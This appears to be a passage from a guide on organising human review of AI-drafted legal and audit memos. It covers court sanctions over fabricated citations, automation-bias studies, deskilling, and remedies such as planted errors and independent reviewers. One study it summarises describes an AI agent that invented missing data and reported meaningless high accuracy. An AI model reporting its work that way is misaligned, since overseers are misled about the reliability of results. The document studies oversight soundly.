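| Basis | A 5% error rate in 400 claims from ten earlier memos, adjusted because the signal flagged none of the five |
| Main assumptions | The same model and prompt, similar debts, independent errors |
| Not covered | Omissions, errors in the ledger, and mistakes the model makes in every run |
| Most likely serious error | A distorted account of when a late debt counts as in default |
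| Severity | High: the partner could accept an allowance that is too low by more than the €50,000 materiality figure |
| Next step | Read the five sources before the partner decides |

The form keeps likelihood and severity separate because they call for different responses. A 30% chance of a wrong paragraph number may justify only a quick text search, while a 3% chance of a material error in the accounts may justify an hour of an expert's time. If the firm can estimate the loss in money, it can multiply that amount by the chance of error and compare the result with the cost of checking.

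Once the auditor has read the five sources, the 10% no longer applies. If all five claims are correct, the main remaining risks are that the auditor misread a source or that the memo left something out, and the form should be updated to reflect this.

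## Why human review misses errors and how to organise it

An estimate of the errors left in a memo depends on someone having actually done the checks it describes. Firms rarely publish accounts of failed reviews, but courts do when lawyers file briefs that cite nonexistent cases. The court orders often record who checked what and who assumed that a colleague had done it.

### Checks that nobody carried out

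In June 2025 a lawyer for Affable Avenue, a company accused of trademark infringement, asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. By his own account, he found cases through web searches, put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and never checked the citations himself. He said he "didn't have the time" to visit a law library. He blamed the automated checks for introducing the errors, but Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases in the first place. Under either explanation, the brief still contained the 14 invented cases after three rounds of AI review.

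A lawyer for another defendant found most of the fake citations within two days, simply by looking. Affable's lawyer asked him to check the corrected draft too, then filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October the court also ordered Affable's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had exposed the fake citations.

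He worked alone, but the same thing can happen in a firm with many reviewers. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), a firm of about 440 lawyers was trying to overturn a $24 million verdict. One partner used ChatGPT for her part of the motion and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, which does not exist. She did not read the case, and she knew that other partners would review her work. Lead counsel, who signed the motion, looked for typos and factual mistakes. He told the court that nobody, including himself, expected him to check more than 58 cases.

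The court accepted that he could not read every case, but held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading *Mack*, a newly discovered, favourable ruling on the most disputed question of evidence in the trial.

Lead counsel then told the court three times that only one citation was wrong. The opposing lawyer found 14 places where the motion misrepresented the cases it cited. The firm blamed AI for only two false citations, one in this motion and one in another. Much of the rest may therefore have been ordinary carelessness that the same review failed to catch. The court ordered lead counsel to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. Together these sums equal the opposing lawyer's 59.5 hours of work at $1,000 an hour.

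Errors caught in a draft can still reach the final document if nobody checks the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, with seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. Courts have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge in October 2026 after a law clerk's AI-assisted draft became an order that cited a non-existent decision.

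### What the number of court cases means

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. The Straits Times put the total at 1,600 in June 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company, reports that the database had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted or how many of those contained false material. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. The count also depends on volunteers who report cases and on how much work Charlotin can do himself. He told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much" (*AI-Faked Cases Become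 Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

The same problem affects comparisons between firms. In a Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases from the database, 90% of the law firms were small or had a single lawyer. Small firms may have fewer people to check a brief, but they may also use general chatbots more often or face opponents who look harder for errors. The database is useful for learning how reviews fail, but to measure how often they fail, researchers need to know beforehand which answers are wrong.

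### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with advice the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the advice themselves and made it wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
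| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps include both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice, so they overstate the harm. Still, even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the advice was wrong. A firm that looked only at the middle column would have thought all three groups were equally safe as reviewers.

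Training in the use of AI may not be enough to prevent reviewers from missing its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of such training. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

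Both experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer would usually encounter, and errors are harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task like checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Reading a memo is a different task, but the result suggests that reviewers will become less watchful as systems improve. In the invented lease review, where the system is wrong in 4% of cases, a lawyer who checks 25 leases a day will encounter about one error a day.

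### Whether a person and a system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.23, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.39). This contradicts the assumption, common among firms, that a person with an AI system must do at least as well as either alone.

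Two of the experiments show when a pair can help:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People overruled the system too often when it was right about the hotel reviews, but they knew enough about the birds to tell when it was wrong. In general, pairs tended to gain when people were better at the task than the system, and to lose when the system was better. Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current language model.

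A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), fits the pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers gave it complete cases and a carefully written prompt, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to gather the facts first.

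One way to get more accurate decisions from a person and an AI system is to give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public, with questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the model alone, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

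On 8.9% of the questions the model was wrong and people were right, so perfect sorting would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the sorting depended on stated confidence, and the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On questions about deception, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Experts might do better than these members of the public, particularly on technical questions.

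Sorting has worked in a narrower setting, breast cancer screening. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) trained a program on past screening records to learn when to accept an AI system's reading and when to pass the image to a radiologist. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* estimates that the program would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. It was trained on thousands of images with known outcomes, and few law or audit firms have that many past cases with known outcomes.

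A human and an AI may make better decisions together than either does alone, but that isn't enough to justify pairing them. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that two poor decision-makers can improve on their separate results and still be poor. An average gain can conceal losses for some groups of people, and a tiny gain may take hours of extra work. A firm should therefore record the pair's actual error rate, the time it takes and its results on different kinds of case.

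### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be good at the task, but may lose that skill by leaving the work to the system. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without it in the three months after. The same doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

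The fall of six points has a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but there may be causes other than loss of skill. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Critics such as Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, note that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, which suggests that patients or working conditions may also have changed. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose by using AI.

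Novices, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. These pupils did 48% better in practice than pupils without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment did not include trainee auditors, but they also learn by working through problems that an AI system can now do for them.

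People who know a subject do not always use that knowledge. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend 30 minutes working with an AI agent to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left. By default, the agent made up the missing information from the same figures it then used to make predictions, so the high accuracy it reported was meaningless. Of the 15 people who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

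Experts understood their results better than novices, scoring 51% on questions about their own work compared with 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who gave the whole job to the agent and ran out of time to review it. The people who understood their work best had finished much less of it (30% compared with 76%). People who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result, but their work was no better.

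These figures come from 20 people at one company, so they are only a guide to what to test elsewhere. Two designers completed every part of the task but could answer none of the questions about it, so finished output seems to be a poor measure of a reviewer's performance.

### Evidence for the remedies

The most popular remedy is to ask reviewers to form their own view first, but the evidence for it is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice about meals, including having them decide before seeing it. Taken together, these methods reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, although people disliked them. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view first agreed less with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. *From Tool to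 Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, found no significant difference in accuracy between seeing the AI's opinion first (85%) and seeing it second (82%).

A first view therefore protects against bad advice but risks making people stubborn about good advice. It makes most sense where the reviewer is at least as good as the system, or where omissions are the main danger. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought, which the firm can later compare with the right answer.

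The court orders and an older experiment support naming one person for each check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them answerable for other things, such as speed, would probably not help. In the Illinois case, a list with a name beside "open every cited case" would at least have shown that nobody was doing it.

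A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, barely more than one careful reviewer would catch alone. This worry is realistic, because *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or miss a problem the system had not flagged. The second reviewer should therefore start from the sources, without seeing the first reviewer's marks.

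A firm can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some in the work. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a firm plants 20 errors in old memos and a reviewer finds 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. It would take around 80 planted errors to narrow that range to ten points either way. The firm should base the planted errors on real mistakes, spread them thinly through ordinary work and keep a list so that none reaches a client. If reviewers know a batch is a test, the result will only show how well they check when they are trying hard.

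Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving people short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. No one seems to have run a comparable test with professional documents.

Laboratories have long limited how much work one person may review. American rules let one technician examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, or about five minutes a slide. Having a limit doesn't prove that it prevents errors, and no trial seems to have found the right limit for AI-assisted legal or audit work. A firm can still work out whether its schedule leaves time for the checks it relies on. At ten minutes a case, checking the 58 cases in the Illinois motion would take nearly ten hours of a reviewer's time.

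Sending people only the cases the system is uncertain about saves the most time, but it works only as well as the system's uncertainty predicts its errors. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, uncertainty predicted errors poorly. The firm should therefore also check a random sample of the confident cases, and stop sorting cases by uncertainty if the system got too many of the sampled cases wrong.

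### Assigning the checks

The remedies with some evidence behind them fit together in a small team. In the invented audit case, the team reviewing the AI system's memo on the €400,000 debt might divide the work like this:

| Check | Who does it | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| List the issues and estimate a suitable allowance, before reading the memo | The auditor | The list, the figure and the reasons |
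| Compare every amount and date with the ledger and bank statement | A trainee | The document and page opened for each |
| Read every cited paragraph in full | A colleague who knows IFRS 9 and has not seen the auditor's notes | Whether each one supports the claim |
| Check the memo again after any correction | Whoever found the error | The new wording and its source |
| Confirm that the other checks took place, and open the source that matters most | The partner who signs | The source read and any remaining doubt |

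The partner's row follows from the Illinois order. A partner who can't read everything can still read the one source the conclusion depends on, especially if that source is new to the team and very convenient. In this example, it would be the evidence that the customer's refinancing will succeed.

Having the trainee match the amounts costs more than using a program, but it teaches the trainee what a ledger looks like when something is wrong. The firm could also have staff judge one debt in ten without AI. That would preserve some skill, and comparing their judgements with the system's would show whether there is still anything the reviewers judge better than the system.

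### When to remove a weak reviewer

If a reviewer adds little, it may seem better to let the system decide alone. The expected-cost test assumed that reviewers never spoil a right answer, but real reviewers do. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. The error rate after review is:

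p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × s

Review lowers the error rate only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × s, where p is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer corrects eight of them, or 20%. If the reviewer also changes 2% of the 960 right answers to wrong ones, that adds about 19 errors. The total rises from 40 to 51, so the results would be more accurate without the reviewer. If the reviewer changes only 0.5%, the total falls to about 37 and the reviewer is worth keeping.

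The standard becomes stricter as systems improve. With 40 errors in 1,000, this reviewer can spoil at most one right answer in 120 without adding more errors than they remove. With ten errors, the limit is about one in 500. Defenders of human review therefore have to count the mistakes that reviewers introduce as well as those they catch.

But counting errors ignores how serious each one is. If each of the eight corrected errors would have cost $10,000 and each of the 19 new ones costs $1,000, the reviewer prevents $80,000 in losses and causes $19,000, even though the results are less accurate. A reviewer who is poor at judging ordinary cases may also be the only person who would notice that a document is missing, or that the system has started to misread a new type of lease. Removing the reviewer can also break a rule that requires human involvement, and it leaves the client with nobody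 who can explain the decision.

Before removing a reviewer who performs poorly, the firm should find out why. Someone with 96 seconds per file and no access to the sources may be able to catch errors when given ten minutes and the documents. If better conditions don't help, the firm can take away the reviewer's power to change routine answers and give them a narrower job, such as gathering missing facts, handling complaints or checking the few cases where an error would be severe. It should also have people judge a random sample of cases without the system, since otherwise it can't tell when the system has become worse than the people it replaced.
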